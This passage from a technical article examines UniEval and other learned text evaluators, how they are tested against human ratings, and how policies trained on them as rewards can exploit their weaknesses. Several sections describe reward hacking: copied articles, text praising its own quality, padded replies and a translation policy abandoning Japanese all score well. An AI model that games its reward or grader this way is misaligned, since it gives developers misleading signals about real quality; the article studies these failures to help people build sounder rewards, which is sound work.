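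For the consistency dimension, the program alters facts. It can substitute an antonym ("open" for "close"), edit a number, replace a name ("Station Road" for "Mill Street") or cut part of a sentence. In one of the paper's examples, a judge had rejected a court request, and the program changed this to "wasn't rejected".

For fluency, the program picks a random span of words and repeats, deletes or shuffles it. The span's length is drawn from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 5. A shuffle could produce "The council voted on Tuesday Mill close Street to the bridge until March."

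The program makes examples for relevance the same way as for coherence, except that it replaces several sentences rather than one. The script in the released code instead replaces the whole summary with the first three sentences of a similar article.

It is also unclear which texts served as the good examples. The paper describes them as reference summaries, but the released script uses the first three sentences of the article, and the code for using the references is disabled. For relevance, the reference would make a poor positive example because T5 would be comparing it with an identical copy. The good summary in the paper's example for relevance does look like the opening of an article. Using the first three sentences also has an advantage, since they were rated more coherent than the references in the data collected by Fabbri and colleagues.

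Some of the labels are wrong. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that deleting an unimportant span, such as "on Tuesday" here, can leave a fluent sentence that is still labeled disfluent. By the script's rules, about 4% of the supposedly disfluent texts should also be unchanged, because a span can contain no words and a shuffle can restore the original order. These errors are random, unlike the invalid Sudoku grids ending in 7 that Pang and colleagues planted, so they probably add noise to the fluency score more than they create a loophole.

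### One dimension at a time

Zhong and colleagues found that training a single evaluator on a mix of examples for all four dimensions made it worse at some dimensions than a model trained on that dimension alone. This problem is known as negative transfer.

They therefore trained T5 on the dimensions one at a time, in the order coherence, fluency, consistency, relevance. Each stage after the first also includes a random 20% of the data from every earlier stage, so that T5 doesn't forget the earlier dimensions. The fluency stage has 30,000 new examples and 6,000 old ones, and the relevance stage has 30,000 new and 18,000 old. A developer can add another dimension in the same way without retraining from scratch.

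The table below compares the versions by their Spearman correlation with the expert ratings of Fabbri and colleagues. The correlation is calculated over the 16 summaries of each article, then averaged across articles.

| Training | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate evaluators | 0.546 | 0.472 | 0.433 | 0.463 | 0.479 |
| One evaluator, all dimensions together | 0.495 | 0.435 | 0.419 | 0.424 | 0.443 |
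| One evaluator, in sequence | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 | 0.474 |
| In sequence, without intermediate tasks | 0.477 | 0.403 | 0.414 | 0.395 | 0.422 |

A single model trained on the dimensions in sequence performed almost as well as four separate models. It was better at judging coherence and fluency and worse at judging consistency and relevance. The main reason to use it is therefore convenience.

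It is unclear how much the training order contributed. Zhong and colleagues argue that the model should learn basic features of language, such as fluency, before dimensions that require more understanding, yet their sequence begins with coherence. They compared this sequence only with training on all dimensions together, so the gain could come from the order, from training in stages with replay, or from both.

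Practice on other questions made a bigger difference. Leaving out the intermediate tasks lowered the mean correlation by 0.052, compared with 0.031 for giving up the sequence. Zhong and colleagues also removed one kind of question at a time, using the four separate evaluators:

- Without the text-comparison questions, the correlation for consistency fell from 0.472 to 0.417.
- Without the opening-sentence questions, coherence fell from 0.546 to 0.498.
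- Without the questions about acceptable English, fluency fell from 0.433 to 0.415.
- Without the general reading questions, all four fell, and the mean dropped from 0.479 to 0.456.

Removing the general reading questions lowered the mean the most, although they make up only 16% of the practice material. Zhong and colleagues explain this by arguing that varied questions teach T5 to attend to the question. Some other differences, such as a rise of 0.003 in fluency without the text comparisons, are too small to interpret.

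The separate evaluators' results also show how much the dimensions overlap. The evaluator trained only on relevance had a correlation of 0.543 with the experts' coherence ratings, higher than its 0.463 with their relevance ratings. The coherence evaluator did only slightly better on coherence, at 0.546. This is unsurprising, since the damaged examples for both dimensions contain sentences from other articles. The consistency evaluator, which was trained on altered facts, had a correlation of only 0.176 with the coherence ratings. A reward that adds UniEval's coherence and relevance scores may therefore count much the same thing twice.

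### Averages, sums and dialogue

People usually notice false or ungrammatical text sentence by sentence, so UniEval scores the m sentences of a summary separately for consistency and fluency and takes the average:

s = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_m) / m

For fluency, the scorer supplies one sentence at a time, which is a small mismatch with the training examples, which are whole summaries, and with the question, which refers to a "paragraph".

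A second version of UniEval scores replies in conversations. Its training data cover coherence, naturalness, groundedness (whether the reply uses a given fact) and engagingness, in that order. The bad examples for coherence are replies from other conversations. The bad examples for engagingness come from a small chatbot that receives only one sentence of the conversation and tends to give dull replies.

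Engagingness has its own formula. Zhong and colleagues follow *Compression, Transduction, and Creation* in treating it as the total volume of interesting facts in the reply, so they add the sentence scores instead of averaging them:

s = s₁ + s₂ + … + s_m

The engagingness score has no upper limit, while scores for the other dimensions stop at 1. In an example from the released code, a two-sentence reply explains that the three-line menu on websites is called a hamburger button. The reply scores 1.75 for engagingness.

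A user can also add a dimension without any training by writing a new question. UniEval's scores for "Is this an understandable response in the dialogue?" correlated at 0.468 with human ratings, although T5 had never trained on understandability. *FRABench and UFEval* later extended this idea by training an evaluator meant to handle unfamiliar criteria for both text and images.

### What the design leaves open to optimisation

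Zhong and colleagues built UniEval to compare finished systems and did not use it to train a policy. The weaknesses below are inferences from its design, and tests on fixed texts support some of them.

The most general one concerns the training data. With equal numbers of good and damaged examples, the score that minimises the training loss for a text x is

s(x) = p_good(x) / [p_good(x) + p_damaged(x)]

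where the two terms are the probabilities of x among the good and the damaged examples. A score of 0.9 therefore means "probably undamaged", which is not the same as "90% as good as a summary can be". In addition, a policy's summaries are neither undamaged human text nor human text with a swapped name or a shuffled span. As training moves the policy further from both, both probabilities approach zero, and the training data no longer determine their ratio. The score then depends on how T5 happens to generalise.

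In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared UniEval's scores for several texts that were clearly unacceptable as summaries with its scores for the reference summaries of 100 news articles.

| Text in place of a summary | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference summary | 0.897 | 0.859 | 0.919 | 0.781 | 0.864 |
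| The whole article, copied | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.915 | 0.869 | 0.920 |
| A claim to be a good summary | 0.903 | 0.857 | 0.959 | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| A claim to be a bad summary | 0.859 | 0.611 | 0.919 | 0.862 | 0.813 |
| Reference summary of a random article | 0.577 | 0.044 | 0.925 | 0.704 | 0.563 |

The third row is a text that begins "Answer: Yes, this is a really coherent and consistent summary" and contains nothing from the article. Its mean score was higher than that of the human summaries. He et al. suspect that T5 tends to keep its answer consistent with the text before it, but the denial in the fourth row also scored 0.813. Both kinds of text are very different from anything in UniEval's training data. ROUGE-L, despite its faults, gave the text in the third row less than half the score of the reference summaries (0.126 against 0.286).

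Copying is probably the more serious risk for a summariser in training. A policy can learn only from texts it samples, and a news summariser is very unlikely to start writing about its own coherence. But summarisers already copy phrases from the article, and a policy could gradually copy more. He and colleagues point out that a copied article does not strictly fail on any of the four dimensions as UniEval measures them. None of UniEval's questions is about whether a summary is short. If the good examples were the opening sentences of articles, as in the released script, T5 also learned to associate copied text with quality.

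The rules for creating damaged examples also never omit an important fact while keeping the text fluent, add padding, or repeat a complete sentence. The mean UniEval score failed He and colleagues' truncation test, in which the score should fall each time they cut more off the end of a summary. A policy might therefore learn to write short, safe summaries that score as well as full ones, much like the two-token summaries that Pang and colleagues got from a faithfulness reward.

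UniEval could also miss repetition, because it scores consistency and fluency one sentence at a time. A summary that contains the same true, grammatical sentence twice gets the same two scores as one that contains it once. Only the coherence and relevance scores could reflect the repetition, and T5's training data had no examples that labeled repetition as a flaw.

However, UniEval was not among the metrics that failed when He and colleagues repeated the last four tokens of a text many times or switched the order of its sentences. The repeated tokens resemble the damage used in UniEval's fluency training, but none of its rules changes the order of sentences. T5 evidently detects some faults that it was never trained on, so a gap in the rules suggests a loophole but does not prove that one exists.

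When sentence scores are averaged, a policy can raise its reward by adding true sentences as well as by correcting false ones. In the bridge example, the false sentence scored 0.10 and the true one 0.90, for an average of 0.50. Adding three more true sentences at 0.90 would raise the average to 0.74 and leave the error in place.

The incentive is even plainer for engagingness, which is a sum over sentences, so any extra sentence with a score above zero raises it. The hamburger-button reply has an overall score of 1.12, the average of 1.75 for engagingness and four other scores that are all about 0.95 or higher. Raising those four to a perfect 1 would add less than 0.03 to the overall score, while a third sentence with an engagingness score of 0.8 would add 0.16 if the other scores held steady. A policy trained on this reward would therefore gain far more by lengthening its replies than by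 improving them. Averaging the sentence scores or capping the sum would remove most of that incentive, but the score would no longer measure the total volume of interesting facts.

The scorer also cuts its input off at 1,024 tokens, and the article comes last, so T5 never receives the end of a long article. A true statement drawn from the missing part may therefore score badly for consistency, which would push a policy towards summarising the beginnings of articles. For coherence, the input starts with the whole summary, so a longer summary also leaves less room for the article T5 is supposed to judge it against.

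Finally, the formula discards the sum of the "Yes" and "No" probabilities, which could help flag text unlike the training data. UniEval trains T5 to answer only "Yes" or "No", so the sum should be close to 1 on familiar text, but it might be lower on unfamiliar text. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.009 and "No" 0.001, T5 has put 99% of its probability on other tokens, yet the score is 0.9, the same as for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The released scorer computes both probabilities but returns only the ratio. Anyone using UniEval as a reward could also record the sum, with almost no extra computation, and check by hand the summaries for which it is unusually low.

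## How the dimension scores are tested against human ratings

Meta-evaluation means testing an evaluator, usually by correlating its scores with human ratings. Zhong and colleagues tested UniEval on SummEval, Fabbri and colleagues' collection of rated summaries. SummEval contains 1,600 summaries, written by 16 systems that each summarized the same 100 articles. Three experts and five crowd workers rated each summary. The crowd workers' average ratings had almost no correlation with the experts', so researchers normally compare evaluators' scores with the expert ratings alone.

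### Ranking systems and ranking summaries

An evaluator's scores can match human ratings on which system is best and still be unreliable for single summaries. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) therefore defines two correlations. Let x_ij be the evaluator's score for system i's summary of article j, and z_ij the human rating of the same summary.

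- System-level correlation: average x_ij and z_ij over all articles for each system, then correlate the two sets of averages.
- Summary-level correlation: correlate x_ij with z_ij across the systems for one article at a time, then average the results over all articles.

Suppose three systems each summarise two articles, and people rate the systems the same way both times (the numbers are invented):

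| System | Human rating, both articles | Evaluator, article 1 | Evaluator, article 2 | Evaluator, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| B | 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 |

The averages rank the systems correctly, so the system-level Kendall's tau is 1. On each article, however, the evaluator ranks one of the three pairs wrongly, so the summary-level tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. Averaging cancels these errors. In reinforcement learning, random errors also partly cancel over many samples, but errors that always favour the same kind of text do not.

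A measure can also have a high system-level correlation with a dimension it doesn't assess. Fabbri and colleagues tested a simple measure of copying, the average length of the passages that a summary shares word for word with its article. Its tau with the experts' consistency ratings was 0.65. Only two of the evaluators they tested had a higher tau, and ROUGE-1's was 0.53. Systems that copy whole sentences rarely get facts wrong, so the measure ranks systems well without checking facts. Even summary length had a tau of 0.43. A policy could raise the first score by copying more and the second by writing longer summaries.

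Another difficulty is that many of the systems are nearly tied. Ten of them averaged 4.9 or more out of 5 for consistency, so their order depends on differences of less than 0.1. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, recalculated ROUGE's correlation using only pairs of systems with similar automatic scores, since researchers usually need to compare such systems. Their best estimate was close to zero.

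Summary-level correlation is more relevant to GRPO, because both compare texts written for the same source. But the SummEval summaries of an article come from 16 different systems, some much worse than others. A GRPO group comes from a single policy, so its texts are probably more alike and harder to rank.

### UniEval's correlations

Zhong and colleagues reported summary-level correlations. The first five columns of numbers are Spearman's rho, and the last is Kendall's tau.

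| Evaluator | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Mean rho | Mean tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.167 | 0.160 | 0.115 | 0.326 | 0.192 | 0.150 |
| BERTScore | 0.284 | 0.110 | 0.193 | 0.312 | 0.225 | 0.175 |
| BARTScore | 0.448 | 0.382 | 0.356 | 0.356 | 0.385 | 0.305 |
| UniEval | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 | 0.474 | 0.377 |

UniEval's mean rho is 23% higher than BARTScore's, which made it the best evaluator of its kind in 2022. Kendall's tau is easier to interpret, because an evaluator orders (1 + tau) / 2 of all pairs as people do if there are no ties. On that assumption, UniEval agreed with the experts on 69% of pairs and BARTScore on 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

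A specialised evaluator could match UniEval on a single dimension. The relevance evaluator from *Compression, Transduction, and Creation* had a correlation of 0.428 with the experts' relevance ratings, compared with 0.426 for UniEval.

For dialogue, Zhong and colleagues used Topical-Chat, a set of conversations in which each reply should draw on a given fact. UniEval's mean rho was 0.577, compared with 0.403 for USR, the best earlier evaluator that could score several dimensions, and 0.244 for ROUGE-L. These correlations cover individual replies from different conversations, so they are not directly comparable with the article-by-article figures for summaries.

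UniEval's advantage shrank on a task it had not been trained for. Zhong and colleagues tested the summarisation version with new questions about sentences describing restaurants and hotels. Its mean rho with human ratings was 0.282, compared with 0.263 for BARTScore.

### Agreement falls as summaries improve

A single correlation for the whole collection can hide differences in how reliable an evaluator is on good and bad text. In *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) looked for such differences among 12 of the SummEval systems. For each system, they calculated the average human rating of its 100 summaries and the correlation between an evaluator's scores and the human ratings of those summaries. They then correlated these two numbers across the systems. A result near zero would mean that the evaluator is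 equally reliable for good and bad systems, while a negative result would mean that it is less reliable for good ones.

Most of the significant correlations were strongly negative. Kendall's tau was −0.79 for BARTScore on coherence, −0.85 for GPT-4 on relevance when prompted to give a reason and then a score, and −0.64 for ChatGPT on consistency. On consistency, ChatGPT agreed with the experts reasonably well about systems with an average rating below 3.5, but much less, and erratically, about those above 4.7. ChatGPT also chose the better system in an average of 58.5 out of 66 pairs, but in only 7 of the 11 closest pairs.

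The rating scale could explain part of this, because when nearly all of a system's summaries are rated 5, there is little variation for any evaluator to correlate with. The pattern was weaker for ROUGE and never significantly negative, though ROUGE correlated only weakly with the ratings to begin with. Shen and colleagues used 2023 models and did not test UniEval. Even so, the result is a warning for anyone using an evaluator as a reward, because successful training moves the policy towards good summaries, where these evaluators were least able to tell better from worse.

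### Does each score measure its own dimension?

Shen and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes scored one dimension for reasons that belonged to another. For example, it lowered consistency scores because summaries were repetitive, and fluency scores because they left out important details. If a consistency score also depends on style, a policy might raise it by writing more smoothly without correcting any facts.

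One way to check for this is to correlate each score with the human ratings for every dimension. Zhong and colleagues did so for the four versions of UniEval that they had trained on one dimension each:

| Version trained on | Human coherence | Human consistency | Human fluency | Human relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.546 | 0.337 | 0.324 | 0.418 |
| Consistency | 0.176 | 0.472 | 0.366 | 0.176 |
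| Fluency | 0.324 | 0.276 | 0.433 | 0.236 |
| Relevance | 0.543 | 0.324 | 0.340 | 0.463 |

For each dimension, the version of the evaluator trained on that dimension predicts human ratings best. However, the relevance version predicts human ratings of coherence better than it predicts ratings of relevance. In dialogue, the naturalness version correlated almost as strongly with human ratings of engagingness (0.528) as with ratings of naturalness (0.547).

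These figures are hard to interpret because the qualities tend to occur together. A system that writes incoherent summaries often chooses the wrong content too, so even perfect relevance scores would correlate with coherence. Conversely, a score can correlate best with its own dimension and still be biased by the others.

### How CorrGap works

Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, proposed a more direct test. They define inter-dimension dependence as the influence of a text's other qualities on its score for one dimension. Their measure, CorrGap, compares an evaluator's accuracy on texts that are about equally good on each dimension with its accuracy on texts that are better on some dimensions than others. If style affects a consistency score, for example, the errors should appear mostly in summaries that are well written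 but inaccurate, or accurate but badly written.

To calculate CorrGap for consistency, a researcher first converts all the human ratings to percentiles, because a 4 may be a poor rating on one dimension and a good one on another. The next step is to find how far each summary's consistency is from its other qualities:

Δ = |consistency percentile − average percentile on the other dimensions|

The smooth but false summary of the Mill Street bridge story might be at the 10th percentile for consistency and at the 80th, 90th and 70th percentiles for the other three dimensions. Those three average 80, so Δ is 70. A summary at the 60th percentile for consistency, with an average of 55 on the other three, has a Δ of 5.

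The researcher then splits the summaries at each consistency rating in half by Δ. Among summaries rated 3, for example, the half with larger Δ goes into the uneven group and the other half into the even group. This gives both groups nearly the same mix of consistency ratings. Otherwise, one group might have a wider range of ratings, which would raise its correlation for reasons unrelated to inter-dimension dependence.

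Finally, the researcher correlates the evaluator's consistency scores with the human ratings in each group and takes the difference:

CorrGap = |correlation in the even half − correlation in the uneven half|

If tau is 0.50 in the even half and 0.30 in the uneven half, CorrGap is 0.20, or 20 points. An evaluator that ignores the other dimensions should have a CorrGap near zero. To test whether a gap could be due to chance, Li and Chaturvedi split the texts at random 1,000 times and compared the resulting gaps with the actual one.

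The first of two checks on the measure used FactScore, which breaks a summary into small factual claims and calculates the share that the article supports. Style should have little effect on FactScore. Its CorrGap for consistency was 5 to 6 points with three different language models, which was not statistically significant. A general judge, a language model prompted to score text, had a CorrGap of 12 to 22 points with the same models, all statistically significant.

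The second check used human ratings with added errors. Some errors were random, while others moved a rating towards the text's ratings on other qualities. CorrGap generally detected the second kind even when it affected only a third of the ratings, and showed no significant gap when all the errors were random. It was less sensitive on the smallest dataset, which has 140 texts.

CorrGap also assumes that the human ratings are independent. Li and Chaturvedi found that raters agreed about equally often in both halves, and took this as a sign that other qualities had not influenced the ratings. This is fairly weak evidence for SummEval, because the experts could see each other's scores in the second round and three people can share a bias.

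### Accurate judges with large gaps

Li and Chaturvedi applied CorrGap to ten language models and three ways of prompting them, across news summaries, dialogue, stories and summaries of reviews. On SummEval, all four dimensions had significant gaps in 22 of the 24 combinations they tested. Whenever a gap was significant, the judge was less accurate on the uneven texts.

The table below adds three of these judges to the earlier evaluators. Each judge wrote a short analysis before giving its score. The figures are averages over the four dimensions of SummEval.

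| Evaluator | Kendall's tau | CorrGap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.150 | not tested |
| BARTScore | 0.305 | not tested |
| UniEval | 0.377 | not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.418 | 25.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.461 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.476 | 20.3 |

GPT-5.4-mini had the best overall results of the ten models. Ignoring ties, it ordered about 74% of pairs as the experts did, compared with 69% for UniEval. The comparison is rough because judges that give whole-number scores from 1 to 5 produce many ties, which different versions of tau treat differently. The SummEval ratings have also been public since 2020, so a recent model may have been trained on them.

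The gaps are large compared with the differences between evaluators. Llama 3.3 70B had an average tau of 0.30 on the uneven summaries, and its 30-point gap implies a tau of about 0.60 on the even ones. This means it agreed with the experts on about 80% of pairs when a summary's qualities matched and 65% when they did not. Separate scores are most useful for uneven texts, because an overall score would do nearly as well for the others.

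Choosing a more accurate judge does not solve the problem. Llama 3.3 70B was nearly as accurate as GPT-5.4-mini, but its gap was almost ten points larger. Bigger models generally had higher correlations than smaller ones, but their gaps were not consistently smaller.

The gap was larger for some dimensions than for others. Averaged over three models, the gap on SummEval was 34 points for fluency, 32 for coherence, 22 for relevance and 21 for consistency. On Topical-Chat, it was only 1.5 points for engagingness. The gaps on SummEval also tended to be larger among good summaries. For Llama 3.3 70B, the gap was 11 points among summaries with a human rating of 3 or less on the dimension in question, and 32 among the rest. This is another reason to expect an evaluator to become less reliable as a policy improves, although the dialogue data mostly showed the opposite pattern.

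UniEval's CorrGap is unknown because Li and Chaturvedi tested only prompted language models. It could be smaller for consistency and fluency, because UniEval scores both one sentence at a time and scores fluency without using the article. The correlations of the relevance version suggest that the gap would be larger for relevance and coherence.

### Editing the judge's reasons

Li and Chaturvedi also developed a partial remedy, DimCheck, for judges that write an analysis before they give a score. In one example, a judge scored the relevance of a summary about Chelsea's offer for the footballer Yoshinori Muto. In its analysis, the judge rightly mentioned missing details, but also faulted the summary for a factual error and a lack of clarity.

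DimCheck prompts the language model to delete remarks in the analysis that concern consistency and not relevance. It then repeats this for coherence and for fluency. In the Muto example, the first pass removed the remark about the factual error, and a later pass removed the remark about clarity. If the analysis has changed, the judge scores the summary again using the edited version.

The three models tested removed something from between 56% and 84% of the analyses, but only 8% to 10% of the scores changed. Human raters compared 60 pairs of analyses and agreed with DimCheck about which contained more irrelevant material 95% of the time for one model and 85% for the other two.

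| Judge | Mean tau before | Mean tau after | Mean CorrGap before | Mean CorrGap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.415 | 0.420 | 18.3 | 16.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.404 | 0.403 | 16.1 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.407 | 0.404 | 16.4 | 13.9 |

These averages cover all four datasets. DimCheck reduced the gap by about two points without making the judges noticeably less accurate. It did better than telling the judge to ignore the other dimensions, which slightly widened the gap on SummEval for all three models. Most of the gap remained, possibly because the judge rereads the whole text when it gives the new score, so qualities it no longer mentions can still affect the result.

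DimCheck requires a lot of computation, which is an obstacle to using it in training. With Llama 3.3 70B on four graphics cards, scoring SummEval took about 20 minutes and editing the analyses took about another 120. Li and Chaturvedi also trained a smaller model to do the editing in a single pass. It took 20 minutes on one card and gave similar results.

### Damaging text on purpose

Correlations depend on the texts in the collection, and SummEval contains only the mistakes its 16 systems made. Tianxing He and colleagues instead damaged human-written text in known ways and checked whether the average score fell. For most kinds of damage, they increased the amount step by step, and an evaluator failed if its score did not keep falling. In these tests, UniEval gave high scores to copied articles and to texts that included praise of their own quality. They also tested a range of other learned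 evaluators.

Many metrics failed a test in which He and colleagues cut off the ends of summaries, which should have lowered the scores. BERTScore's precision measures how much of the summary matches the reference, and its recall measures how much of the reference the summary covers. Truncation lowered recall but raised precision, so the usual combination of the two did not fall. Precision may have risen because different summaries of the same article are most alike at the beginning.

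MAUVE, an evaluator for open-ended writing, used the language model GPT-2 to represent each text by its final token. Replacing ten tokens at the start of each text with random ones lowered the score by 1.3%, but replacing ten at the end lowered it by 99.4%. When He and colleagues used RoBERTa, another language model, instead of GPT-2, random tokens lowered the score by 90% to 96% wherever they were placed.

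Evaluators that measure quality by probability had a different weakness. In one test, He and colleagues strung together random choices from the ten most common four-word sequences in a set of Wikipedia articles. GPT-2 scored this nonsense at −4.5 and real Wikipedia text at −25.6, where higher is better. Training had led Yan and colleagues' translation model to exploit a similar weakness by repeating "Mallorca!"

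He et al. found that evaluators built on BART or T5 gave higher scores to summarisers built on the same model, and they recommend against using the same pretrained model for both the system and its evaluator. The bias appeared in scores based on the probability of a text, so it may not apply to UniEval, which uses yes/no questions. It would still be worth checking for before using UniEval to train a summariser based on T5.

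Passing these stress tests doesn't show that an evaluator agrees well with people. BLEU passed every translation test, but learned evaluators correlate better with human ratings. He et al. therefore recommend using stress tests alongside correlations, and combining evaluators with different weaknesses.

A pass also guarantees less for a reward than for a test metric. It means only that the average score fell, and many individual texts can still have scored higher after being damaged. Researchers can test only the kinds of damage they think of, while a policy can find others by trial and error.

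### Should a good metric become a reward?

Gehrmann argues that people who build reward models could learn a great deal from this work on testing evaluators, but seldom do. For each year from 2021 to 2025, Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers on evaluation metrics and 300 on reward models, then searched the titles and abstracts of the works they cited for words such as "metric" and "reward". Fewer than 10% of citations went from one field to the other, while almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to other work on reward models. Keyword searches sort papers crudely, but the journals and conferences cited by the two groups of papers showed a similar separation.

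Two small experiments suggest what this separation costs. One used the harder translation questions from a benchmark for reward models, where the task is to pick the translation that people rated higher. The benchmark's creators had concluded that reward models needed more sophisticated methods for such questions, but they had not tried an evaluator designed for translation. Gehrmann added CometKiwi, from 2022, which has only 550 million parameters. The figures are percentages of correct choices:

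| Evaluator | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| CometKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

CometKiwi was the best evaluator of translations into Chinese and nearly matched the best on German, but it was clearly worse on translations into English. This is a stronger reason to include specialised evaluators in such comparisons than to replace general models with them.

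The other experiment used SEAHORSE, a large collection of human judgements of summaries in several languages. Raters judged whether the article supports everything in the summary, which is close to SummEval's consistency dimension. On 7,793 summaries, an evaluator trained on SEAHORSE data had a correlation of 0.59 with the human answers. Prompted language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations between 0.42 and 0.50.

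The trained evaluator may have learned these raters' habits as well as how to check facts, and Gehrmann mentions such annotation quirks as a possible explanation. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answer 89% of the time, while human raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Because the two models agree so often, they probably make many of the same mistakes, so using one to check a policy trained on the other's scores would be a weaker test than it seems.

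Despite these similarities, Gehrmann does not want the fields to merge, partly because of Goodhart's law. If everyone trained and tested on the same few scores, models could improve on those scores without getting better at anything else. Gehrmann recommends sharing methods for collecting ratings and testing evaluators, but keeping the evaluators separate.

### Accuracy and training results

The best evidence about a reward comes from training a policy on it. RewardBench, an early benchmark for reward models, measures how often a model gives the better of two answers the higher score. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies. According to Gehrmann, the paper also found that a summary giving more weight to a reward model's failures predicted training results better than an average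 did. This makes sense if training leads a policy to exploit an evaluator's weak points.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) shows that a reward model's benchmark score can matter little for the policy trained with it. Six reward models, all built on versions of the same language model as the policy, scored between 59.9 and 68.7 on the benchmark. After PPO training, the policies' average results on other tests were all between 59.5 and 60.4, and the policy trained with the highest-scoring reward model ranked fourth.

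Other reward models, built on a different language model from the policy's or trained on different kinds of prompts, did well on the benchmark and in best-of-N selection but fell behind in PPO. Best-of-N is therefore an imperfect substitute for a training run. It tests how well an evaluator chooses among texts the starting model already writes, while PPO changes what the policy writes.

Part of the explanation lies in the size of the scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the starting policy writes, training is slow, however accurate the ranking. In technical terms, the reward has low variance under that policy. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of four summaries:

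| Summary | True quality | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Evaluator A ranks all six pairs correctly, and evaluator B gets one wrong. In the simplest kind of policy, with one adjustable parameter per summary, a small training step raises the average true quality in proportion to

Σ (quality − mean quality) × (score − mean score)

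This is 0.05 for A and 1.1 for B, so the less accurate evaluator improves the policy 22 times as fast at first. Speed matters because training runs are finite and the KL penalty can easily outweigh small differences in reward.

GRPO changes this comparison because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores. The two sums become about 4.5 and 3.8, which puts A slightly ahead. But an error of just 0.02 in A's scores could reverse the order of two neighbouring summaries.

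UniEval's fluency score may not help much in training a policy that already writes grammatical sentences. In tests by He and colleagues, human-written summaries and summaries of the wrong article both averaged 0.92 for fluency. The policy would probably get similar scores for all its summaries, so training would have few differences to learn from. The score could still be a useful reward for a weaker policy that makes many grammatical errors.

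*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves more generally that the best reward model depends on the policy at the start of training, so a ranking of evaluators on a fixed set of texts cannot determine which one to use. Before training, a developer could at least score several of the policy's summaries of the same article, then check whether the scores differ by more than the evaluator's typical error and whether people prefer the higher-scoring summaries.

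## Putting several scores into one reward (from 2023)

A reinforcement learning algorithm needs one number for each text. A developer who has separate scores for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance therefore also needs an aggregation rule, which turns them into a single training signal. The usual rule is a weighted sum:

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_d s_d

UniEval's default overall score is an equally weighted sum. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a dialogue model on six scores whose weights change during the conversation. Rapport counts for more in the early turns, and progress towards the speaker's goal counts for more in the middle.

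A weighted sum lets a gain in one quality offset a loss in another, at a rate set by the weights. Suppose consistency has a weight of 0.6 and fluency 0.4. A summary that scores 0.80 for consistency and 0.60 for fluency gets a reward of 0.72. If the policy rewrites it so that consistency falls to 0.70 and fluency rises to 0.80, the reward rises to 0.74. The less accurate summary gets the higher reward, even though consistency has the larger weight. The rate is also the same everywhere on the scale, so a fall in consistency from 0.95 to 0.85 lowers the reward by the same amount as a fall from 0.30 to 0.20.

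### Stated weights and effective weights

The weights that a developer chooses are not always the ones that training follows. GRPO compares texts within a group, so a score that hardly varies within the group has little influence, whatever its weight. In this invented group of four summaries, consistency has a weight of 0.7 and relevance 0.3:

| Summary | Consistency | Relevance | Weighted sum | GRPO advantage |
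|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.884 | 1.33 |
| B | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.824 | −0.48 |
| C | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.856 | 0.48 |
| D | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.796 | −1.33 |

Summary B is more consistent than C, but training makes C more likely and B less likely. The consistency scores have a standard deviation of 0.02 and the relevance scores 0.10. Multiplying these by the weights gives 0.014 and 0.030, so relevance has about twice the influence of consistency.

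Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove a general version of this. If the reward is a plain sum and the group is large, the correlation between score i and the GRPO advantage is

(σ_i² + X_i) / (σ σ_i)

where σ_i is the standard deviation of score i, σ is that of the total, and X_i is the sum of the score's covariances with the other scores. When the scores vary independently, this is just σ_i/σ. For the weighted scores in the table, it is 0.42 for consistency and 0.91 for relevance.

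The same team trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The reward was BLEURT plus jReadability, a measure of how easy a Japanese text is to read. With Llama-3.2-3B as the policy, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while BLEURT fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The policy learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing in Japanese.

One of its "translations" was an English paraphrase of the first part of the source sentence. It scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT, a total of 1.56. A Japanese translation of the same sentence scored 0.40 and 0.69, a total of 1.09. Unequal variances are therefore only part of the problem, because the English text had the higher sum. Reversing the ranking would have required giving BLEURT about five times the weight of readability.

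### Normalising each score separately

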